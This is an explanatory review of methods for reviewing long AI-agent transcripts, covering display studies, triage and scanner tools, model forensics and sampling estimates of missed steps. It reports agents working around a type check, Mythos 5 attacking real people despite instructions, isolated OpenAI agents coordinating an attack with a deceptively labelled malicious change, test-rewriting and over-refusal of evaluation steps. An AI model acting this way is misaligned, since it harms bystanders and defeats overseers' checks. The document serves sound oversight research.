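- The citation display gave a short written justification of the answer, with phrases linked to screenshots.
- The specification listed the requirements that the answer had to meet, marked as met or not, and the assumptions the agent had made.

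Participants saw the agent's answer to a question and decided whether it was correct. On some questions, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as correct. The full display was always available beside the shorter one. Each design had its own three questions, two of which the agent had answered wrongly.

| Design | Accuracy when the agent was wrong | Accuracy when the agent was right | Average time |
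|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

Participants did best with the specification, but they also took longest with it. They went back to the full display eight times with the specification, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations, so some of its advantage may come from the extra reading.

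The comparison also depends heavily on which questions each design got, because each design had only two wrong answers. The percentages correspond to 15 of 23 judgements for the specification and 9 of 23 for the flowchart. Even if one treats those judgements as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 54 percentage points. Someone who rejected every answer would have been right 66% of the time overall, more often than participants were with the flowchart (57%) or the citations (63%).

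### Why the flowchart misled people

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they most often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

A flowchart of the agent's steps can reveal that one is missing. One participant rejected a list of family hikes because the agent had never checked whether the people recommending them had children. But a flowchart doesn't show how well the agent carried out each step, so a sensible step done badly looks the same as one done well.

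A flowchart of the file-server run would show the agent finding matching files, checking some of them, testing its script, deleting the duplicates and confirming the free space. A careful person might follow the same plan. A specification would list the assumption that files with the same name and size are identical, the mistake that lost the ledgers.

Supporting evidence also persuaded some participants to accept wrong answers. Several didn't open all the screenshots behind a claim, so linking a summary to its sources doesn't ensure that anyone checks them.

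Some participants found the specification, which left out the process altogether, hard to follow because it separated facts from the order in which the agent had found them. On average, participants liked the full display least of the four, but the eight whom the researchers asked ranked it best for checking an answer.

### The combined interface

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added a specification to the full display. A green tick, yellow question mark or red cross showed whether each requirement was met, unknown or contradicted. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the participant to the relevant text and screenshot.

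Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the standard display. Half of the answers with each display were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web themselves.

The study reports effects as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The counts in the first two rows below follow from the published averages.

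| Measure | Standard display | Combined interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 | – |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 | – |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when the participant caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when the participant missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

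Participants caught the same number of wrong answers with both displays. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people rejected with the standard display.

The change in confidence may matter more than the time saved. With the standard display, people who accepted an answer were more confident when it was right (5.05 on average) than when it was wrong (3.64). With the combined interface, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so their confidence no longer indicated whether the answer was right. Asking for a second opinion only when the first reviewer is unsure would then be much less useful.

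Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed. The ticks reflected the agent's own record, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly recorded it as met. Any summary that relies on the agent's account of its work can repeat the agent's mistakes.

The study is too small to rule out a benefit from better displays. If the judgements were independent, 13 out of 24 with each display would be compatible with a true gain or loss of up to about 28 percentage points. The interval for time includes zero. The interval for confidence only just excludes it, and the study made many comparisons. The study also used only four different wrong answers, and every participant worked for a large technology company.

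The conditions also differed from those of a long review. Many participants checked the answer by doing the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. That wouldn't be practical for a run that took an agent eight hours. Participants also judged whether an answer was right without naming the step at fault. None of the three studies showed people steps chosen by resampling, replay or a judge model, so they don't test whether those methods help a reviewer.

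### Tools that choose what reviewers read

The Microsoft displays condense one run at a time. Evaluators also have tools that search large collections of transcripts and pick out passages for a person to read.

In Docent, a reviewer describes a behaviour in ordinary language, a language model searches the transcripts for examples, and the tool groups similar ones into clusters. According to Transluce, Docent revealed that agents had tried to use software packages that were missing from their test environment. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate on the InterCode benchmark from 68.6% to 78%. The benchmark had therefore been understating what the model could do, but the increase measures the agent's performance rather than the reviewer's. Transluce says Docent makes analysis faster, but its overview includes no figures for time saved or for the share of problems that reviewers find.

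Inspect Scout is an open-source tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Meridian Labs. It runs scanners, which are programs or language-model prompts that look for a particular pattern. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* gives examples of such patterns, including refusals, attempts to use unavailable tools, and signs that a model has recognised a test.

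*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with 1,247 transcripts from hacking exercises in which a model did unexpectedly badly. The researchers read some low-scoring runs and found that the agent had declined to perform key steps, often calling them "too dangerous". They then built a scanner that searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few cases, but when the researchers read further, they found clear refusals that contained none of those words. Different models also refused in different language, so a scanner that worked for one model could fail on another.

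For this reason, UK AISI recommends having people label a sample of transcripts and comparing their labels with the scanner's results. One person may be enough for a factual question, such as whether the agent produced valid code. Deciding whether an output was harmful may take several people, because people may disagree about harm.

For reading by hand, Dubois and colleagues also suggest sampling runs of different lengths, runs that nearly passed or failed, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, since these may involve an unintended shortcut. Rare but important kinds of transcript should make up a larger share of the sample than they would in a random one.

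They suggest reading roughly five turns before and after a moment of interest in a transcript. In the file-server run, a reviewer who did this would see why the spot check at step 4 was inadequate. They also suggest asking a language model for the "critical juncture", where the agent departed from a known solution. This works only if a solution is known, and models usually pick the wrong step when they look for the decisive one in a long transcript.

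Automated Information Triage comes closest to showing reviewers a set of pivotal steps. A keynote at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, *From Scores to Process Evidence*, presented it as a way to review long evaluations. The procedure has two stages:

1. Experts define what the evaluation is meant to establish, what counts as success, which milestones and files matter, and how reviewers should assess them.
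2. Scanners, checks of the files the agent produced, and a judge model turn each transcript into key decision points, a narrative of the run, and evidence linked to its source.

Asking experts first could help a reviewer find things that didn't affect the outcome. For the file-server run, the experts could require the system to flag any folder the agent had no reason to open, which would include the payroll folder it opened in step 3. The narrative is riskier, because a smooth account of a run could reassure readers in the same way as Microsoft's flowchart.

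The keynote abstract mentions a case study from AI research but gives no figures for accuracy or time saved. It lists as open questions whether the signals are valid, whether they work on other kinds of task, and at what point helping a reviewer becomes making the judgement for them.

### Finding out why a model did something

A reviewer who has found the important step may still not know why the agent took it. For example, an agent that deletes code that monitors it may have been trying to make a program faster or to avoid oversight. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls investigating the reason "model forensics". It distinguishes misalignment, where a model knowingly acted against the user's intentions, from a mistake, where the model caused harm without realising.

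*Model Incrimination* (2026) tested a simple procedure in six simulated settings. The investigator reads the model's reasoning to find possible explanations, works out what each one predicts, changes the prompt or environment, and reruns the model.

In one setting, the open model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a software library and then save its work to the project's history. The check looked for type errors, which are places where code uses the wrong kind of data. The library already contained many such errors, so the check blocked the save. Kimi could either fix them all or break its instructions by working around the check. It worked around the check in 13% of runs. Its reasoning often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work."

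The researchers tested three explanations:

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model avoids laborious work | Workarounds become rarer when there are fewer errors to fix | Confirmed |
| The model misunderstands the task and thinks it shouldn't fix the errors | When asked about the situation in the third person, it sometimes advises leaving the errors | It never did |
| The model knows the user would object | When it can choose how broadly a reviewer will look, it picks a narrow review more often after a workaround | It showed no such pattern |

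They concluded that the model tends to avoid effort. The third result is harder to interpret because Kimi might have recognised the test, misunderstood what the choice of review meant, or known that the user would object but not tried to hide anything. *Model Incrimination* therefore leaves open whether Kimi knew it was acting against the user's wishes.

A remark about effort might have had no influence on what Kimi did. It became good evidence of the cause only after the number of errors turned out to affect the rate of workarounds. Someone who read only the selected sentence couldn't have known this.

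Changing one thing at a time can still miss a cause. Aditya and Gerson found this in *Why Did My Model Do That?* with a related model, Kimi K2.5. While improving an email to investors, the model came across a document showing that the main client used the company's product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, it added a warning to the email. Removing the ethical concerns from the material lowered this to 35%, while other single changes lowered it by roughly ten points or less. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several factors together.

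Replacing Myanmar with Sweden made no difference alone, but it lowered the rate once several other factors were removed. The model's explanations for its warnings were also a poor guide to what mattered. They included many reasons, and ethical concerns were not the most common, even though removing them had the largest effect.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests using resampling to decide where to look in long transcripts. If the agent used live services, a language model may have to simulate their responses during resampling.

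### Rerunning a real incident

UK AISI used this approach after an incident in July 2026. During one of its cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. The model's reasoning described them as simulated characters. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines whether that belief explained what the model did.

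They used compaction, a routine process in which a model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. Editing a summary is much easier than making a long transcript consistent with a change. They produced a summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the targets were real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with simulated tool results and no internet access. Separately, they gave it the same edited summary and asked it directly about the targets.

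After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking would cause harm and was outside the exercise. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

A false belief about the targets therefore can't fully explain the behaviour, and asking the model about its situation was a poor way to predict what it would do. Five of the other six models showed a similar gap, although for some it depended on the wording of the question. The team left GPT-6 Astra out of this analysis because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to be reliable.

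The rerun transcripts also show how selective reading could fail. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, so a reviewer who looked for such reasoning would have found nothing in the rest.

### Reading 1,300 transcripts from one incident

Another incident that month produced far more text than anyone could read. AI agents at OpenAI that were meant to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident.

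OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators suspected the set was incomplete, so they took a random sample of the agents' messages and tried to find the transcripts those messages came from. OpenAI repeated this with a larger sample and estimated that the set held only about 30% of the activity related to the attack.

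OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts that matched a simple search for the agents' main message board. The two sets overlapped and contained about 1,300 transcripts in total. In a new sample, the agents in this collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The investigators would have missed most of what happened if they had used only the first selection, even if they had read it perfectly.

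Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even if each were only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all. The investigators instead had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, often with each agent directing others, read the transcripts and pick out a small number of excerpts for people to inspect. This used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript.

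The people then checked as much as they could, but this was difficult because messages and snippets of reasoning made little sense without a lot of surrounding text. The analysis agents also wrote more than a thousand pages, which often didn't highlight the most important findings. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

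METR also worried that the analysis agents often accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent review the episode, it suggested that the first analysis agent might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

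METR published no accuracy rate for the analysis agents. It believes that a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that no team could have done a comparable investigation by hand in the time available.

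## What does a triaged review miss that a full review would catch?

METR's investigators learned how much their first set of transcripts had left out only by checking a random sample of the agents' messages. Similarly, a reviewer who reads only selected steps of one transcript can't tell from those steps what the others contain.

No published experiment seems to compare how the same reviewer, human or model, does with only the most influential steps and with the whole transcript. In some similar tests of sabotage monitoring, one model copies out suspicious excerpts and a second model judges only those. This has sometimes worked better than having one model read everything. At other times it has worked worse, partly because the first model can fail to copy the lines that matter. Other evidence comes from experiments that hide part of a run for unrelated reasons.

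### The same judge with and without the steps

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a customer-support desk where a scripted agent handles refund requests by following a written procedure. A program produced 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six kinds of fault, by making one change to a correct run each time, such as skipping the check that the customer is eligible. The same 14-billion-parameter model judged these and 100 correct runs twice, once from only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, and once from all the steps. The counts below were calculated from the published rates.

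| Runs the judge flagged | Request and reply only | Every step |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that leave the reply unchanged (200) | 109 | 200 |
| Faults that change the reply (100) | 75 | 57 |
| Correct runs (100) | 33 | 0 |

The reply-only judge raised the 109 flags in the first row without detecting the faults. When a fault leaves the reply unchanged, this judge reads the same text for the faulty and correct versions of a run, and it flagged both equally often. On the faults that change the reply, it flagged the faulty version 41 percentage points more often than the correct one, compared with 57 points for the judge that saw every step. Anyone testing a triage method should therefore also run it on matching correct transcripts, because a reviewer that flags readily will flag many faulty transcripts by chance.

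A final reply is a much cruder selection than a good triage method would make. But the skipped eligibility check is a problem for any method that selects steps, because the fault is a missing step. A reviewer who sees only the refund would have to know that a check should have come first, and then look for it.

The advantage of seeing every step was less clear when a language model, rather than a script, ran the support desk. A rule checker found faults in 13 of 60 such runs, all because the agent stopped too early. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of those 13 runs, but also 18 of the 47 the checker passed. The judge that saw every step flagged 6 of the 13 and 4 of the 47. Subtracting each judge's flag rate on passed runs from its rate on faulty runs gives 46 percentage points for the reply-only judge and 38 for the judge that saw every step, so these runs give no evidence that seeing every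 step helped. The sample is tiny, though, and the checker can't detect two of the six kinds of fault.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) varied how much of a reasoning trace its monitors could see. The monitors missed 38.3% of errors when they read the finished trace and 42.2% when they read it step by step. They named the exact faulty step 26.1% of the time with the finished trace and 19.6% of the time step by step. Seeing later text seems to help a little, but reading step by step also requires many separate decisions, which could explain some of the gap.

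### Influence spread over many steps

Selecting a few steps works best when a few steps largely determined the outcome. Macar and colleagues studied a case where this wasn't true. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice exam questions, sometimes with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. They chose 40 questions where the hint raised the model's chance of giving the hinted answer by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they found a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

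They then measured how much of the bias each part of the trace carried:

1. Cut the trace off after its first sentence.
2. Attach that text to the same question with the hint removed.
3. Let the model continue 100 times and record its answers.
4. Repeat with the first two sentences, then three, and so on to the end.

The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually over the whole trace instead of jumping when a particular sentence was added, so the bias usually did not come from a single sentence. The model also wrote "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, 30% less often when it had seen a hint. A triaged review would also miss these absent doubts, because they don't appear in any step it could select.

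Suppose 40 sentences each raise the chance of the wrong answer by 1.5 points, for a total of 60. With 100 rollouts per sentence, changes that small would be indistinguishable from noise. Even a perfect ranking wouldn't help much, because the top four sentences would account for only 6 of the 60 points.

Someone who read the whole trace might not do much better. They would see the hint in the prompt and could suspect it, but the trace would look like ordinary reasoning that happened to reach a wrong answer. Rerunning the model without the hint revealed the bias.

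The résumé study by Macar and colleagues is an even clearer example. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, decide whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. The résumé stayed the same, but the name varied to suggest a Black or white man or woman. For each résumé, they measured how the chance of an interview changed with each of 32 groups of similar sentences. Calling the candidate overqualified lowered the chance a lot, and even noting that the candidate was bilingual often lowered it.

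Sentences that raised the chance of an interview appeared somewhat more often for the Black female candidate than for the white male one (correlation 0.25). On average, 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision came from differences in which sentences appeared, though this was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in such traces. Someone reading one trace in full would find a plausible remark about seniority and have no reason to object. Detecting the bias requires comparing many traces for different names.

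### Harm that leaves the result unchanged

The case for full review is much stronger when an agent does something wrong that doesn't affect its task. In the file-server run, a needless look into the payroll folder at step 3 would have no influence, because the chance of success would stay at 80%.

The score changes if the outcome includes the harm. Suppose success also requires that the agent open only the folders it needs. Suppose too that 5% of rollouts from the prefix of step 3 open the payroll folder, independently of whether they otherwise succeed. The chance of meeting the stricter standard is then 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% before step 3 and zero after it, so step 3 now has a drop of 76 points and ranks first.

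But the stricter standard misses a different decision. The run has already failed that standard by step 4, so the decision to trust names and sizes now has a drop of zero. A reviewer would do better to score each kind of harm separately than to combine them into one test, but they would have to think of each kind in advance.

Severity is a different measure from influence. It is how much harm a step does or risks, whatever its effect on the result, and it can put the steps of a run in a very different order:

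| Step | Drop in the chance of success | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 3, opens the payroll folder | None | High, since it exposes private data |
| 4, trusts names and sizes | 50 points | Low on its own, since nothing has changed yet |
| 8, empties the bin | 20 points | High, since nobody can undo it |
| 9, checks free space | None | None |

An influence ranking can also miss cheating if it ranks steps by the largest drop in the measured chance of success. If an agent rewrites a failing test so that it always passes, that chance might jump from 20% to 100%, which would put the step at the very bottom of the ranking. Ranking by the size of the change in either direction avoids this problem.

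Problems appear to be common in successful runs. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined three models on τ-bench, a benchmark where agents handle airline bookings and shop orders. τ-bench scores agents mainly on the final state of the database. Between 27% and 78% of the runs it counted as successes broke at least one of six standards, such as following company policy or reporting data accurately. A language model made most of these judgements. Two of the six standards concern how well the agent served the user, so not every violation is a safety problem.

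*Willful Disobedience* (2026) found a procedural violation in 48 of the 58 runs (83%) that had a perfect score on the successor benchmark. That figure needs even more care because the most common violation across all the runs, with 449 of 723 instances, was writing a message to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. This broke the instructions but hardly calls for an investigation. Reporting every violation can overwhelm a reviewer with trivial findings, so a full review also needs some way to rank them by severity.

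### Causes that back each other up

Suppose an agent makes two mistakes, and either one is enough to ruin the run. If you delete only one from the transcript, the other still causes the failure, so each mistake scores zero when tested alone.

Rerunning the agent gives a different result, but it is also misleading. Suppose the agent can make two mistakes, each independently half the time, and either one causes failure. In a run with both mistakes, its chance of success starts at 25%, falls to zero at the first mistake, and stays there at the second, so the first gets all the blame. If a developer fixes only that one, the agent will still fail half the time. Shapley values would split the blame equally between the two mistakes, but they require much more computation.

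Several studies of reasoning traces give evidence of such backup. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) tested four ways of changing a single step, including removing and paraphrasing it, while leaving the rest of the trace in place. The outcomes of all four were highly correlated. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since the model could often recover the right answer from other steps even when the changed step was important. Dalton's experiment on carrying digits also suggests redundancy, as do the ideas that return after deletion in Macar and colleagues' blackmail traces.

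*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) corrupted one step of a trace at a time, let the model continue from there, and scored each step based on how often this turned a correct run into a failure. Across ten questions, steps averaged 0.41, and the steps left after pruning averaged 0.88. Some of that rise is automatic because removing low-scoring steps raises the average, and ten questions is a small sample. Still, the model could do without many of the steps in the original traces.

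A step can score low because it had no effect, because something else would have had the same effect, or because the model nearly always takes that step, so resampling can't test it. If two mistakes would each have led to the same outcome, a person reading the whole transcript could spot both without working out which one mattered.

### Small slips under a sound plan

Some of Mohammadi's faults are slips that a reviewer looking for turning points would miss. In one kind, the agent looks up the refund policy for a product number that doesn't exist. In another, it fetches the customer's order a second time when it should have fetched the policy. The refund and the rest of the procedure are correct, so both slips would score zero if the score were based on the refund.

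Finding these slips depended on the judge's instructions as well as on seeing the steps. When the judge saw every step and had to check each one, it caught all 100. When it saw every step but had to decide only whether the reply was acceptable, it caught 32 of the 50 invented product numbers and 6 of the 50 wrong lookups. A reviewer who considers only whether the task went well can therefore miss many slips even with the full transcript.

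Reviewers also need to see what each action returned. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, tested monitors that approve an agent's planned actions before they run. They planted errors that the software would accept, such as exchanging an item for a variant the customer hadn't asked for. They showed each monitor the last one, two, three, five or eight actions up to the error, and the same stretch with the correct action in place of the error. The table gives results for two of the six monitors on online shopping tasks.

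| Actions shown | Llama 3.3 70B: errors rejected | Correct plans rejected | Claude Opus 4.8: errors rejected | Correct plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 98.5% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 100% | 19.4% |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 100% | 100% |

With eight actions in view, the monitors rejected almost everything, so their high catch rates didn't show that they could recognize errors. All six told errors from correct plans best with one or two actions. They did worse with more mainly because the actions hadn't run yet, so the monitors couldn't see the results. When Han and colleagues restored the results, the gap at eight actions between Llama's rejection rates for errors and for correct plans rose from 3.5 to 49 points.

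A full review shows what each action returned, because the finished transcript contains all the results. A triage tool that lists the selected actions without their results would hide this from the reviewer, and tool output is the obvious thing to cut when a transcript is too long.

### How good is full review?

A reviewer who reads everything can still miss things, and there is a limit to what any reader can learn from one transcript. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, expresses the limit as a formula. Take the share of bad transcripts that a monitor blocks and the share of good ones that it approves, and call their average its balanced accuracy. Then

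balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if good and bad transcripts look exactly alike and 1 if they never do. With a TV of 0.2, no reader can exceed 60%, however capable or patient.

Cutting steps from a transcript can only lower this limit or leave it the same. If a triaged review does better than a full one, either the reader made better use of less text or the selection added new information. Resampling adds new information because reruns show what the model would have done otherwise.

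Xu tested the limit with a privacy problem in which an assistant states a personal detail and the monitor must decide whether it came from another customer's records. Xu chose the details so that a leak looks exactly like a correct answer. Monitors that read one transcript were correct about 50% of the time, whether the transcript had 2 turns or 64, as the formula requires.

In another condition, the monitors also got a second run of the same request, with the other customer's data changed, and a rule to block the reply if the stated detail differed between runs. Performance fell with transcript length for only two of the seven monitors, which dropped by up to 39 points, from near-perfect on the shortest transcripts to barely above chance at 64 turns. The other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points.

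This September 2026 test measured whether models could follow an explicit rule for comparing two long records, not whether they could find an unknown problem in one. The transcripts were artificial, and the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, were old by then. Newer models also miss harmful actions more often when those actions are surrounded by a long stretch of harmless work. Xu's most useful finding for a reviewer is that results on short transcripts did not predict which monitors would fail on long ones.

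Long transcripts can also produce false alarms. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) artificially lengthened transcripts of an agent that handles bank transfers. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless runs higher suspicion scores than malicious ones. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five models checked work on 19 compliance tasks, using accounts of how the work was done that varied in detail. The models could always see the evidence against a wrong answer and nearly always caught the errors, but more detailed accounts made some models reject more correct work.

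Seeing a statement doesn't ensure that a model checks it either. In 50 of Mohammadi's faulty runs, the agent followed the procedure perfectly but added an invented promise or claim to its reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that nothing in the run mentioned. The judge that saw every step caught nine of the 50. Eight of those nine contained the same apology with a voucher, and the judge caught only one of the other 42 runs. It usually discussed the reply in its explanation and found nothing wrong.

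Telling the reviewer what to look for can help a lot. In an easier version of Xu's test, the leaked detail was plainly of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every leak, but nine language models averaged 60.9%. Adding a sentence that asked whether the detail was of the right kind raised the average for seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%.

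### Estimating what the unread steps contain

A reviewer can estimate how much a triage method misses by reading a random sample of the steps it didn't select. For example, if the method selects 40 of a transcript's 400 steps, the reviewer might sample 60 of the other 360 and find nothing bad.

If B of the 360 steps are bad, the chance that a random 60 includes none of them is

C(360 − B, 60) / C(360, 60) ≈ (300/360)ᴮ,

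where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps from n. The exact value is 5.05% for B = 16 and 4.2% for B = 17. At 95% confidence, then, up to 16 bad steps may remain among the 300 that nobody has read. If there is only one bad step, the sample will catch it one time in six.

| Unselected steps read, with none found bad | Bad steps that may remain | Chance of catching a single bad step |
|---|---|---|
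| 30 | 32 | 8% |
| 60 | 16 | 17% |
| 120 | 7 | 33% |
| 180 | 4 | 50% |

The reviewer would have to read 342 of the 360 steps, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of catching a single bad one, such as an unauthorised download. Random reading works much better for problems that recur. If the same problem appears in ten of the 360 steps, a random sample of 60 has an 84% chance of including at least one of them.

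The sample also gives an estimate of recall. Suppose the reviewer found eight bad steps among the 40 selected and two in the random 60. At that rate, about 12 of the 360 unselected steps are bad, and the method's recall is 8 / (8 + 12), or 40%. If the random 60 had contained no bad steps, the estimate would be 100%, but up to 16 bad steps could remain among the unselected ones, and recall could be as low as a third.

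These figures assume that the reader recognises every bad step they see. If they recognise only 70%, a review that finds none is consistent with up to 23 bad steps instead of 16. The reader needs to see enough of the surrounding run to judge each step. It also helps if they don't know which steps the method selected. Dubois and colleagues recommend hiding a scanner's results from the people who label its validation set, and reviewing cases the scanner did not flag to learn what it misses.

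Reviewers usually need to pool many transcripts to estimate precisely how often unselected steps are bad. If they read 60 unselected steps in each of 50 similar transcripts and find nothing bad in all 3,000, the true rate is probably below 0.1%, or about one bad step for every three transcripts. This estimate assumes that bad steps occur independently, so it would be too optimistic if they were concentrated in a few runs. It also describes the method's average performance, so it can't show that any particular transcript is free of bad steps.

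### Combining influence, severity and random reading

Each way of choosing steps misses different problems, so a reviewer can divide the budget between them. In the 400-step transcript, the 40 selected steps could be the 20 with the most influence and 20 that severity rules flag. The reviewer could then use the 60 random steps to estimate how much both methods missed. The total would be 100 steps, a quarter of the transcript.

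Reading around the selected steps could cancel out the time that triage saves. If the 40 steps are spread evenly, one falls every ten steps, and reading the five before and after each would cover nearly the whole transcript. To still save time, the reviewer would have to look up only the earlier results that a step depends on, or read more widely only around steps that seem wrong.

Severity rules take little effort to apply because a program can check every step against them. They can flag deletions, payments, permission changes and access to private data, whether or not the action affected the task. They can also catch omissions, such as a refund issued without a prior eligibility check. Mohammadi's checker used eight such rules and caught all 200 faults of four kinds, but missed all 100 faults of the other two kinds, which no rule covered.

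A rule that works on scripted test runs may be much too strict for an agent that can do the job in several acceptable ways. Mohammadi later added a rule that required the agent to use its tools in a set order. It caught all 50 wrong lookups and flagged none of the scripted agent's correct runs. But when the language model ran the desk, the new rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original rules had passed.

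Combining two methods also helps little if they miss the same faults. The judge that saw every step caught 257 of the 300 faults. Also flagging the runs that the eight rules flagged would have raised the total to only 259, because nearly all of the judge's misses were invented statements in the final reply, which the rules don't cover. A separate check that compares each statement in the reply with the record would help more than another general reviewer.

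Dubois and colleagues suggest running several detection methods side by side and having people read the cases where the methods disagree. They also say people should read some transcripts in full. Reading in full gives the best chance of finding a kind of harm that nobody thought to write a rule for. Once a reader has found one, they can add a rule and run it over every transcript, including those already reviewed.
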